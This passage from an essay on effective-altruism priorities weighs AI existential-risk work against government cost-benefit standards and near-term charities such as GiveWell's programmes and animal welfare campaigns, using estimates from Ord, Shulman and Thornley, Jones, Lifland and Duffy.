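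Critics found the alternative even harder to believe. In the comments on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one objected that a constant risk of even 0.01% per century would give humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. Another asked whether, if we woke up in the 41st century, we would really expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st. This argument is weaker than it seems, because anyone who woke up then would already know that humanity had survived.

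The hypothesis matters even if it is unlikely to be true. A 1% chance of the best case in the table adds 8 million lives to the AI programme's expected value, or 80 times the number it saves this century. Thorstad replies that the form of the hypothesis matters too. If the risk fell for a while but returned to its present level from time to time, the safe period would be worth much less.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside one argument about AI because it raises too many questions for one paper. The argument is that a superintelligence might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. If the argument is right, making AI safe would do more for the long term than an equal reduction in the risk from asteroids, because it would also protect us from later dangers.

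### Other work may have lasting effects too

So far, L has included only the value of preventing extinction, on the assumption that the effects of other good works fade. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, challenge that assumption using standard economic models of population. They divide the percentage of all current and future lives lost in a disaster by the percentage of current lives lost. For extinction both are 100%, so the ratio is 1. A lesser disaster has a lower ratio if the population eventually recovers, but it may not recover.

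Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of the world's factories, buildings and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages don't change. In these models people then have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population stays at half of what it would have been. The ratio is again 1. Alexandrie and Eden find a clear tendency to recover only in Thomas Malthus's model, where natural resources limit the population and survivors can support larger families. Even there, the war would have a permanent effect if it also destroyed half of the natural resources.

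The reasoning also applies to good deeds. Alexandrie and Eden imagine saving someone from malaria for $5,000 and investing another $40,000, roughly the world's capital per person, in the region. If the model held forever, the population would be permanently larger by one part in 8 billion. They calculate that this would save about 1,000 times as many lives per dollar as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for work against pandemics.

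They don't compare their package of bednets and infrastructure with AI safety research. For $1 billion, the package saves about 22,000 people now and, if there are 10¹³ future lives, about 28 million later. The AI programme saves 100 million later, 3.6 times as many. But the long-term benefit is 1,250 times the short-term benefit in both cases, so the package would have just as large a share of its value in the long term as AI safety research does.

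Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the estimate literally. The package may be politically impractical, and the model would have to hold even if future technology completely changed how people reproduce. A forum post about the later published version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, adds that real spending seldom affects disasters of only one size. Preparing for pandemics, for example, makes both mild and extinction-level outbreaks less likely.

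AI could determine whether the package has lasting effects. Alexandrie and Eden suggest that machine labour might make the economy grow until it runs short of energy or land. The size of the population would then depend on natural resources again, as Malthus thought. The extra people would eventually make no difference to that size, but preventing extinction still would.

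## Does AI risk work pass a government cost-benefit test?

Even if nearly all the value of preventing extinction lies in the far future, the rest may be enough to justify the work. Shulman and Thornley argue that it is, at least for governments. In their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, they work out what the United States should spend on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters if it values American lives as its agencies already do and ignores the far future. If AI work passes that test, it doesn't need a longtermist justification by the government's standard.

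### The price of a small risk

Safety agencies usually decide how much to spend on small reductions in risk to many people, rather than on rescuing a particular person. They base the amount on what people would pay to reduce their own risk. In an example from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and that total is called the value of a statistical life. In practice, American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

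Agencies also discount later benefits, partly because money could earn a return in the meantime. At 7% a year, a life saved in ten years counts about half as much as a life saved now.

### The calculation

The risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, mostly from his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

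1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

A 17% risk over a century, if constant, is about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of measures for the decade, including vaccines, protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The listed costs total $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of this is for preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion is for AI.

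They assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Such a catastrophe kills at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion, so they give each American at least a 5/9 chance of being among the dead. The rest is arithmetic:

- 0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points off each American's risk of death
- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives in expectation
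- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package's benefit is about 1.6 times its cost. Roughly 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the package passes the test even if benefits to everyone else are left out.

Most of these inputs make the package look worse. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of a life and the highest discount rate, and they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. They think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, and that change alone raises the benefit to about eight times the cost. If we also use $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, or 20 times the cost. They leave out lives saved abroad and lives saved in disasters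 that kill fewer than five billion people.

The result is closer by health care standards. American analysts often approve a treatment if it costs less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. Adjusting that threshold for inflation and growth since 1995 would raise it above $100,000. At $100,000, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, the package as a whole would fail, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its measures would still pass.

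### The AI part on its own

Shulman and Thornley don't give a separate result for AI, but we can derive one from their assumptions. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of AI work breaks even when it cuts the decade's risk by

0.1 × 10/646 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points,

or about 1 in 65,000. That is about 2,800 American lives in expectation. The required cut is about 1 in 52,000 if only Americans alive today count, and about 1 in 117,000 if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

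This target looks easy to meet. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI per century implies about 1% per decade, and the work would have to remove only about one part in 700 of that. AI risk work accounts for 3% of the package's listed cost and would need to provide only 1.5% of its benefit.

The earlier $1 billion programme that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 also passes. When the government counted everyone in the world and did not discount, the programme needed to cut the risk by only 1 in 56 million. A government that counts only Americans and discounts at 7% for ten years would require a cut of about 1 in 1.2 million, and the programme's cut is nearly twelve times that.

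### How much rests on judgement

The $646 billion calculation uses the 0.1-point cut, not the 17% figure, and the size of that cut is a judgement. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar and admit that they don't have the space to defend the claim fully.

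How demanding the test is depends on the size of the risk. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, but the 0.5 points they prefer would remove more than a quarter of it. If the true risk this decade were 0.2%, even a 0.1-point cut would halve it.

The case for spending on pandemic prevention can rest on past pandemics instead of a forecast. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. AI has no similar record, so the case for spending on AI risk depends entirely on estimates of a risk that nobody has observed.

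Ord got his 10% by multiplying the chance of human-level AI by 2120 (50%) by the chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe (20%). A permanent dictatorship would count towards that 20%, so treating the 10% as a chance of five billion deaths could overstate the danger to living people. The 3% for pandemics understates that danger, because it leaves out pandemics that kill billions but allow humanity to recover.

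Other estimates of the risk from AI are not obviously lower. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10% by 2070, and the median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave 5% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Jones (2025), cites a larger survey from 2024, in which the median answer from more than 2,500 researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For his own calculations, Jones assumes 1% over about a decade, which he considers conservative.

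For the other two dangers, Shulman and Thornley report 2025 forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070. The forecasts also imply a 7.6% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen cuts the world's population by at least a tenth within five years. They give no reason to think Ord greatly exaggerated these risks. They don't show that he was too optimistic either, because the events they cover could be much smaller than a global catastrophe.

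### The values agencies use now

American agencies now put a higher value on a life than Shulman and Thornley did. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025 in its running table of values. For the health department, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million.

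Discount rates have gone up too. In 2023 the White House budget office lowered the rate for analyses of regulations to 2%, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. In January 2025 the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) told the office to revoke that guidance and bring back the 2003 version. The health department now uses 3% and 7%. Applicants for federal freight and highway grants must use 7% for all costs and benefits, according to Riesenberg's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026).

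The table repeats the calculation with these values, leaving everything else as it was. The first row is Shulman and Thornley's own case.

| Value of one life | Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Cut at which $10 billion of AI work breaks even |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| $6.6 million | 7% | $609 billion | 1 in 61,000 |
| $14.2 million | 7% | $1.31 trillion | 1 in 131,000 |
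| $14.1 million | 3% | $1.90 trillion | 1 in 190,000 |
| $21.5 million | 3% | $2.90 trillion | 1 in 290,000 |

The official choices change the answer by less than a factor of five. People can easily disagree by more than that about how much $10 billion would reduce the risk from AI.

An agency might also refuse to put a dollar figure on something so uncertain. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting one on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in the air. It argued that its old methods had often given the public "false precision and confidence", as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) adds that EPA is considering other techniques and will still estimate how much emissions fall. An agency that distrusts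 its dollar figures for existing pollution would have more reason to distrust one for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### A calculation for AI alone

Jones asks how much Americans should spend on AI risk if they care only about people already alive. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). He notes that the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. In his March 2025 draft, he finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average is 8.1%.

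His baseline assumptions don't seem to support so much spending. He assumes spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that a year's GDP would remove half of that half, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. The model appears to include the benefits of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one. If the risk were 5%, as in the lower of the survey medians, the same spending would be worth $125,000 per person and would pass the test.

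Even without this correction, the optimal amount to spend is zero in a third of his random simulations, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

A much smaller programme could still be worthwhile. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in 800,000, which is too little to pass the test in any row of the table. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers it by an average of 1 in 40,000 for each $10 billion, which is enough to pass in every row. The first $10 billion ought to do better than Jones's rate because it would pay for the most promising research. His rate was also chosen to describe spending a whole year's GDP, so it may not fit a much smaller sum well. But both rates are assumptions, and the case for the AI spending depends on which is more accurate.

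### Would a longtermist government do much more?

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever more citizens are willing to pay for on moral grounds. They argue that the usual argument, which appeals to the number of future lives, "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. A government that followed it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund more safety, and would soon lose most of its voters.

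They also claim that longtermists would lose little by accepting the more modest policy, because it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. One reason is that the two policies share many of their best projects, including AI safety.

The two policies differ in places. A longtermist government would also pay for refuges. It would probably move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics, because Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war.

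Their other reason is that returns diminish steeply. Cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most effective measures, and many measures make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance and early detection might halve the second, so either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points. Whichever comes second would remove only 0.25 points, because the first has already halved the risk.

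The returns on AI measures could rise for a while before they fall, because some measures make each other more valuable. Tests that find a dangerous model achieve little unless somebody has the power to stop its release, and that power is hard to use well without the tests.

A strong longtermist could agree that the two policies reduce risk by almost the same amount and still think extra spending is well worth it, because they would judge the difference by the expected number of future lives saved. Suppose the extra spending would lower existential risk by another 1 in a million. That is tiny compared with the 1 in 1,000 from the package, but with 100 trillion expected future lives, it would save 100 million lives in expectation.

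Shulman and Thornley's argument is stronger when they compare their policy with current spending. They estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic AI risk. That estimate is probably too low for 2026, but their policy's $10 billion over a decade would be $1 billion a year, ten times that amount. Where governments spend far less than cost-benefit analysis supports, longtermists and other voters can ask for the same increase.

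### Ord's reply

Shulman and Thornley posted a version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, and Ord replied at length in the comments. He was sympathetic to the idea that concern for people alive today could justify substantial spending, but didn't think the argument quite established this.

One of Ord's objections was that the package only just passes as a whole. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to be applied to each part separately, and if some parts do much better than average, others must do worse and would fail. Ord expected governments to fund a noticeably smaller package, leaving more spending for longtermist arguments to justify. He also warned that officials usually disapprove of basing large spending decisions on speculative estimates.

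This objection seems less serious for AI than for the rest of the package. The pathogen monitoring network would cost about $122 billion over the decade, so it would have to produce more than twelve times the benefit of the AI work to break even. But the last billion dollars spent on AI might still fail the cost-benefit test.

Ord's objection about other countries is harder to answer. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth as much, which would make the benefits to Britain about 25 times smaller. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the reduction in risk would be worth about $26 billion to Britain but cost $400 billion. Ten billion dollars of AI work would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 2,600 to be worth it for Britain alone. The same research could therefore count as longtermist by the British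 government's standard but not by the American one, although it protects people in both countries equally.

Thornley agreed that the point about separate parts was important, but replied that the main calculation was very conservative and that each measure could plausibly pass under more reasonable assumptions. He added a paragraph on less cautious estimates to the paper. He also pointed out that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

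Thornley suggested that smaller countries share the cost. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious assumptions, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that the argument is weaker if it depends on them. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a successful agreement. The United States had reason to cut the harmful chemicals even on its own, and more reason if others joined. It may likewise have reason to spend on AI safety alone, but Britain would need an agreement before the spending made sense.

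They also disagreed about whether longtermism would have governments demand too much of their citizens. Ord argued that we can care equally about people in every century and still limit what a government may demand, just as we can care equally about foreigners without giving them everything we have. In *The Precipice*, he proposed spending at least a hundred times as much on existential risks as we do now, and perhaps eventually 1% of the world's income.

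Ord also preferred a broader definition of longtermism. He was inclined to call someone a longtermist if they felt a duty to the 10,000 generations before us and didn't want ours to break the chain, even though that reason concerns the past and doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future.

Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot. He was willing to use them in politics if they helped persuade governments to fund everything that passes a cost-benefit test. But he was concerned that they don't establish how much risk reduction a government should require for each $1 billion it spends.

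## Does AI risk work beat the best near-term charities?

AI work that easily meets a government's standard for cost-effectiveness can still fail to meet a donor's, because the donor could give the money to the best charities instead. An American agency would gladly spend $1 million to prevent one death, but a donor could prevent about 250 deaths with that money by paying for malaria medicine.

GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, currently recommends four programmes. *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that the money GiveWell directed to them from 2022 to 2024 saved a life for an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments to parents who bring infants for vaccination, and $5,500 with mosquito nets.

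### What it costs to save a living person

To compare AI work with these programmes, we can calculate

cost per present life = cost ÷ (people alive now × reduction in the risk of extinction).

The comparison depends on the absolute reduction in risk. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth lowers it by one percentage point, which saves 80 million people in expectation if 8 billion are alive. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, saving that many people would cost between $280 billion and $440 billion, so AI work meets the donor's standard if it can lower the risk by a percentage point for less than that. A $1 billion programme would have to lower the risk by 1 in 28,000 to match vitamin A supplements, or by 1 in 44,000 to match mosquito nets.

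The formula assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and would come soon enough that nearly all of today's population is still alive.

### Alexander's claim and Lifland's reply

Alexander allowed exceptions to his claim that longtermism and thoughtful short-termism rarely differ in practice. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he suggested that a longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, or to change society's values over centuries. But he seldom saw longtermists do these things except for their shorter-term effects. Most of them expected AI either to end civilization or to solve its main problems within a hundred years, so they were planning for the same period as a careful short-termist.

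He had to invent a case where the two would disagree. Suppose we can either rescue a billion people from poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A short-termist would be indifferent, but a longtermist would choose to prevent the war.

Alexander thought that real choices are almost never like this. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse would save about 7,000 lives in expectation, and GiveWell's charities could save that many for $30 million. But he doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million to achieve so little. He wrote that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities, and that $30 million could probably buy a much better chance than one in a million.

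The second reason is the important one, and Alexander gave no evidence for it. *No, longtermism is not redundant*, a forum post from June 2022, made the same criticism of other arguments of this kind. They must show that the next dollar or hour of alignment work does more for people alive today than the best work on global health or factory farming, not just that the risk is high and extinction would be terrible for them. The post's author had seen no convincing estimate that it does.

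In August 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland pointed out that Alexander's break-even rate of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is the same as $3 billion for a reduction of 1 in 10,000. Longtermists were then discussing a fund that would aim to achieve 1 in 10,000 for between $100 million and $1 billion. Alexander's rate was only three times the top of that range, and estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by more than a factor of three. Lifland also thought we can't ignore tiny probabilities, because a day's work by an average AI safety researcher probably lowers the risk by less than one in a million.

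For AI, he started from an old estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would last for thirty years, took the 1% to mean a hundredth of the existing risk, and used Ord's figure of 10% for that risk:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375 per life.

He estimated that it costs $4,500 to save a life through global health work and $450 to do the equivalent amount of good through animal welfare work. By these estimates, AI work is twelve times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, even if future generations count for nothing.

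Lifland's best guesses favoured AI over global health on near-term grounds, but he thought they could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he described all these causes as about equally cost-effective. He concluded that putting existential risk *well ahead* of the alternatives may require caring about future people. That is a reasonable response to such weak evidence, but it doesn't refute Alexander, since a donor who had to act on Lifland's best guesses would still choose AI.

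A better reason to doubt the $375 is that the old estimate may have been too optimistic. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, thought the opportunities available to funders were substantially less effective than 80,000 Hours had assumed. If they were one-twelfth as effective as assumed, AI risk work would lose its advantage over global health.

Lifland also gave a figure of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk work in general, which he took from the proposed fund. A commenter objected that this was only a funding threshold, and that proposing that GiveWell support programmes that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that any exist. Some of the work behind the figure was also meant to help survivors rebuild, which would not save most people alive today. Linch, who had proposed the fund, replied that the numbers came mostly from an afternoon of fairly clear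 thinking, whereas GiveWell's had taken years, but he still thought they could be useful for this comparison. The objection about thresholds doesn't apply to the $375 figure for AI, but that figure isn't a measured result either.

In a comment on Lifland's post, Alexander doubted that such rough numbers could settle how anyone should set priorities. He added that, to the extent he was a longtermist, it was because he thought human extinction would be especially bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland pointed out that the original essay had left this out. Anyone who puts AI first partly because of this belief has reasons that aren't purely near-term.

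### The first dollar and the last

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had made a similar calculation in a newsletter the previous autumn. He found that removing a percentage point of existential risk for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. His break-even is lower than today's $280 billion to $440 billion because he assumed saving a life costs only about $3,000. Ord put the total existential risk before 2100 at about 16%, and Todd thought $234 billion could bring it down to 15%, since the world was spending less than $300 million a year on the most important work.

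But donors decide where the *next* dollar goes, and Todd expected the returns to fall. The first percentage point might cost $10 billion, making it more than twenty times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Another might cost over $100 billion, making it little more than twice as cost-effective at best. He guessed that after tens of billions of dollars, further donations would do between 10 and 100 times less good than the first billion. Someone concerned only with the near term could then easily prefer to fund mosquito nets. He thought we would have to value future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one to keep existential risk at the top of the list, which is far less than strong longtermists usually claim. MacAskill also cited more money going into the work as one reason the agreement that Alexander described was fragile.

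Lifland was less sure that the easiest gains come first in AI safety, because researchers had not yet agreed on a basic approach and some early work might have done harm. Someone who replied to him guessed that each doubling of total spending lowers the risk by about the same amount. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a forum post by a university student, uses a similar rule, in which each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk. The student admits that nobody has measured this.

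If we apply the 5% rule to money, we can work out when the next dollar stops beating a charity that saves a life for $4,000. That happens when total spending reaches roughly

8 billion × $4,000 × risk × 5% ÷ 0.69,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and comes from the doubling.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Total spending at which the next dollar only matches the charity |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | $230 billion |
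| 1% | $23 billion |
| 0.38% | $9 billion |

The lowest risk in the table comes from a group of forecasters with strong track records, who estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. The calculations are illustrative, but they show how two donors who agree about the research could disagree about the next grant because one is more worried about AI.

Spending has grown quickly. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice and leave out most of what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work. At $1.85 billion a year, philanthropic spending alone would reach the lowest total in the table within five years and the highest in more than a century.

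The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which planned to give about $1 billion in 2026. In September it invited people to found new AI safety organizations, offering the largest of them $200 million or more. This could mean the existing groups can't use much more money well, or that there are good projects nobody has started. Coefficient has also set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. We can't infer from the difference which cause is better on near-term grounds, because a funder that cares about future generations has other reasons to prefer AI.

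Taken as a whole, this year's AI safety philanthropy has to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly to match the best near-term charities. At $4,000 per life, the same $1.85 billion would save about 460,000 people, so the AI work has to lower the risk by about 1 in 17,000. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, that means removing 1/1,700 of it. But the early grants could achieve this by themselves, so meeting the target wouldn't show that the last $100 million did more good than it would have done if spent on malaria medicine.

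The near-term charities are growing too. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), it directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026, which it expects will save about 86,000 lives. It thought its grants might reach $1 billion in 2026. Returns to these charities could also fall, although GiveWell reports that needs still far exceed the money available. AI work would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 93,000 to save 86,000 living people in expectation.

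The main estimate in the student's post is that an additional AI safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. That figure includes benefits to about 90 billion people, most of whom don't exist yet. Counting only the 8 billion alive today reduces it to about $450,000 a year. The post's most sceptical estimate is $1 million a year, or about $90,000 if only people alive today count, which may be no more than it costs to employ the researcher.

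The student later acknowledged that one of the main inputs was wrong. The post used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and attributed it to a forecasting group whose actual estimate was 25%. Correcting this would make AI work look much better. But a commenter pointed out that the calculation ignores that safety research could do harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development.

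### Counting the next few generations

Laura Duffy of the research organization Rethink Priorities included the possibility of harm in *Is x-risk the most cost-effective if we count only the next few generations?* (2023). She counted everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years, up to about when her great-great-grandchildren would die. That period is much longer than near-term concerns usually cover, so her method is generous to existential risk work.

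Duffy modelled twelve imaginary projects, each costing $100 million and none specific to AI. For each, she chose the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much it lowers the risk if it succeeds and how much it raises the risk if it backfires. She measured the changes in risk in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

In her fourth scenario, for example, the project has a 90% chance of having an effect, and that effect has a 90% chance of being good. Success lowers the risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion spent, while a backfire raises it by 10% to 60% as much. On average, the risk falls by 1.6 basis points. The table compares some of her scenarios with mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation.

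| Option | Average cut in risk per $1 billion (basis points) | Years of healthy life per $1,000 | Duffy's view of the assumptions |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mosquito nets | – | 19 | – |
| Scenario 1 | 0.2 | 13 | extremely plausible |
| Scenario 3 | 0.8 | 88 | plausible |
| Scenario 4 | 1.6 | 188 | plausible |
| Scenario 6 | 3.2 | 374 | possible |
| Scenario 7 | 7.2 | 844 | possible |
| Scenario 10 | 72 | 8,525 | implausible |

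A project has to reduce existential risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as mosquito nets. To match nets, it should need a reduction of only about 0.15 basis points, or 1 in 67,000. The $1 billion AI programme in the earlier example lowered the risk by 1 in 100,000, so it would be slightly less cost-effective than nets, even counting several future generations. Lifland's estimate for AI implies a reduction of 3.3 basis points, close to scenario 6, which Duffy considers possible but not conservative.

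Duffy calls two options "cost-competitive" if neither is ten times as good as the other, because her estimates are too imprecise to support finer distinctions. By this rule scenario 3 is only cost-competitive with mosquito nets, although she estimates that it does more than four times as much good. A donor choosing between them might still reasonably pick the one with the higher estimate. Her estimates also favor existential risk work in some ways, because she assumes that every project does more good than harm on average and that returns don't fall as spending grows.

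### Donors who dislike gambling

The comparison so far has used averages, which treat a small chance of saving everyone as equal to saving a few people for certain. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes three ways a donor might depart from this approach. They might dislike the risk that their money will achieve nothing or do harm, distrust probabilities that are mostly guesswork, or care most about avoiding the worst outcomes.

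Aversion to making no difference matters most in Duffy's study. Some projects would have a 45% chance of backfiring if they had any effect, and even a slight aversion makes every one of them worse than doing nothing. Safer projects do better, but how much better depends on which of her two models is used. Scenario 4 falls to about a tenth of the value of mosquito nets in one model and stays about twice as good as nets in the other.

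Someone who distrusts uncertain probabilities might still give a project credit for making a catastrophe less likely, whether or not one would have happened. In that case, Scenario 4 keeps most of its lead over nets. But if the distrust is strong, projects that will probably have no effect, and could easily backfire if they do have one, usually rate as worse than doing nothing.

Duffy's summary table seems to show that wanting to avoid the worst outcomes makes existential risk work less attractive relative to the alternatives, although she writes that it makes the work more attractive. In Scenario 4, the work goes from ten times as good as mosquito nets to about as good as them.

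AI alignment may be closer to the riskier scenarios. According to a commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a later calculator from Rethink Priorities assumes by default that a small alignment project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 30% chance of raising the risk of extinction. A donor can accept Lifland's $375 as an average and still prefer nets without making a mistake about the numbers.

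### Animal welfare as a rival

Near-term charities include those that help animals, and some of their campaigns may be harder to beat than mosquito nets because they help very large numbers of animals cheaply. Duffy looked at campaigns that persuade companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. How these compare with existential risk work depends on a hen's "welfare range", which is how much better or worse its life can go compared with a human's.

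Using welfare ranges close to Rethink Priorities' own, with an average of 0.29 for hens if they are conscious, she estimates that the campaigns produce the equivalent of 1,132 years of healthy human life per $1,000. This is about sixty times as much as mosquito nets produce and more than any existential risk project she considers possible. If a hen's range is only 0.01 to 0.04, the figure falls to 73, slightly below scenario 3. The estimate for a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms falls further, from 1,471 to 18.5.

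Lifland's $450 for animal welfare came from an estimate that it is ten times as cost-effective as global health. One commenter objected that the estimate valued animals in proportion to their number of neurons, which is close to the most pessimistic plausible assumption. Another had estimated that chicken campaigns were 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's charities, but only by giving a chicken twice the moral weight of a human. Two donors who agree completely about AI could therefore still disagree about whether it is the best near-term cause, because they give animals different moral weight.

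The campaigns mainly help chickens that haven't hatched yet. Farmed chickens live between forty days and two years, and farmers normally introduce a new system with the next flock rather than moving their current hens. A donor who cares only about creatures alive today would therefore have almost no reason to fund the campaigns. But near-term concerns in the usual sense include those later hens.

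Animals also complicate the value of preventing extinction. If humanity died out, factory farming would end with it. Alexander asked whether this might even reverse the calculation for AI risk, and another commenter concluded that only longtermism can justify existential risk work for as long as factory farming lasts. That conclusion follows only if the suffering of farmed animals outweighs the value of the human lives that extinction would cut short, which most donors probably don't believe.

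### The dispute at 80,000 Hours

The same disagreement came up when 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that most of the very best careers now involved this work. The charity said it was trying to do the most good "over the long term", so the decision didn't depend on AI being the best cause for people alive today.

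In the comments on the 80,000 Hours post, zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, argued that existential risk seems to be the top cause only if one accepts longtermism. Robi Rahman disagreed and cited Alexander's essay. Zdgroff replied that Alexander was writing about how to persuade people, and that one might not need longtermism to think existential risk work is better than whatever the government would spend its next dollar on, but one still needs it to rank that work above global health and animal welfare. Michael Dickens similarly thought that factory farming work looked much more cost-effective in the near term than existential risk work, and that GiveWell's top charities probably did too.

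Greg Colbourn thought AI work could easily beat GiveWell's charities if it paid for a pause in AI development. He suggested that each extra year might cost no more than a few billion dollars, or around $1 per year of healthy life. If AI would otherwise kill everyone, and $3 billion were certain to prevent this for a year, the money would buy 8 billion years of life at less than 40 cents each. A charity that saves a child for $4,000 pays roughly $70 per year of life. On these figures, a donor should prefer the pause if they think the money has more than about a 1 in 200 chance of giving everyone a year they would otherwise have lost, and the charity if they think the chance is lower. Colbourn gave no evidence that a few billion dollars could buy a pause.

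Arden Koehler, who led work on the charity's website, thought the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. She added that putting them first might require caring somewhat about people who don't exist yet.

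## How short AI timelines change the answer

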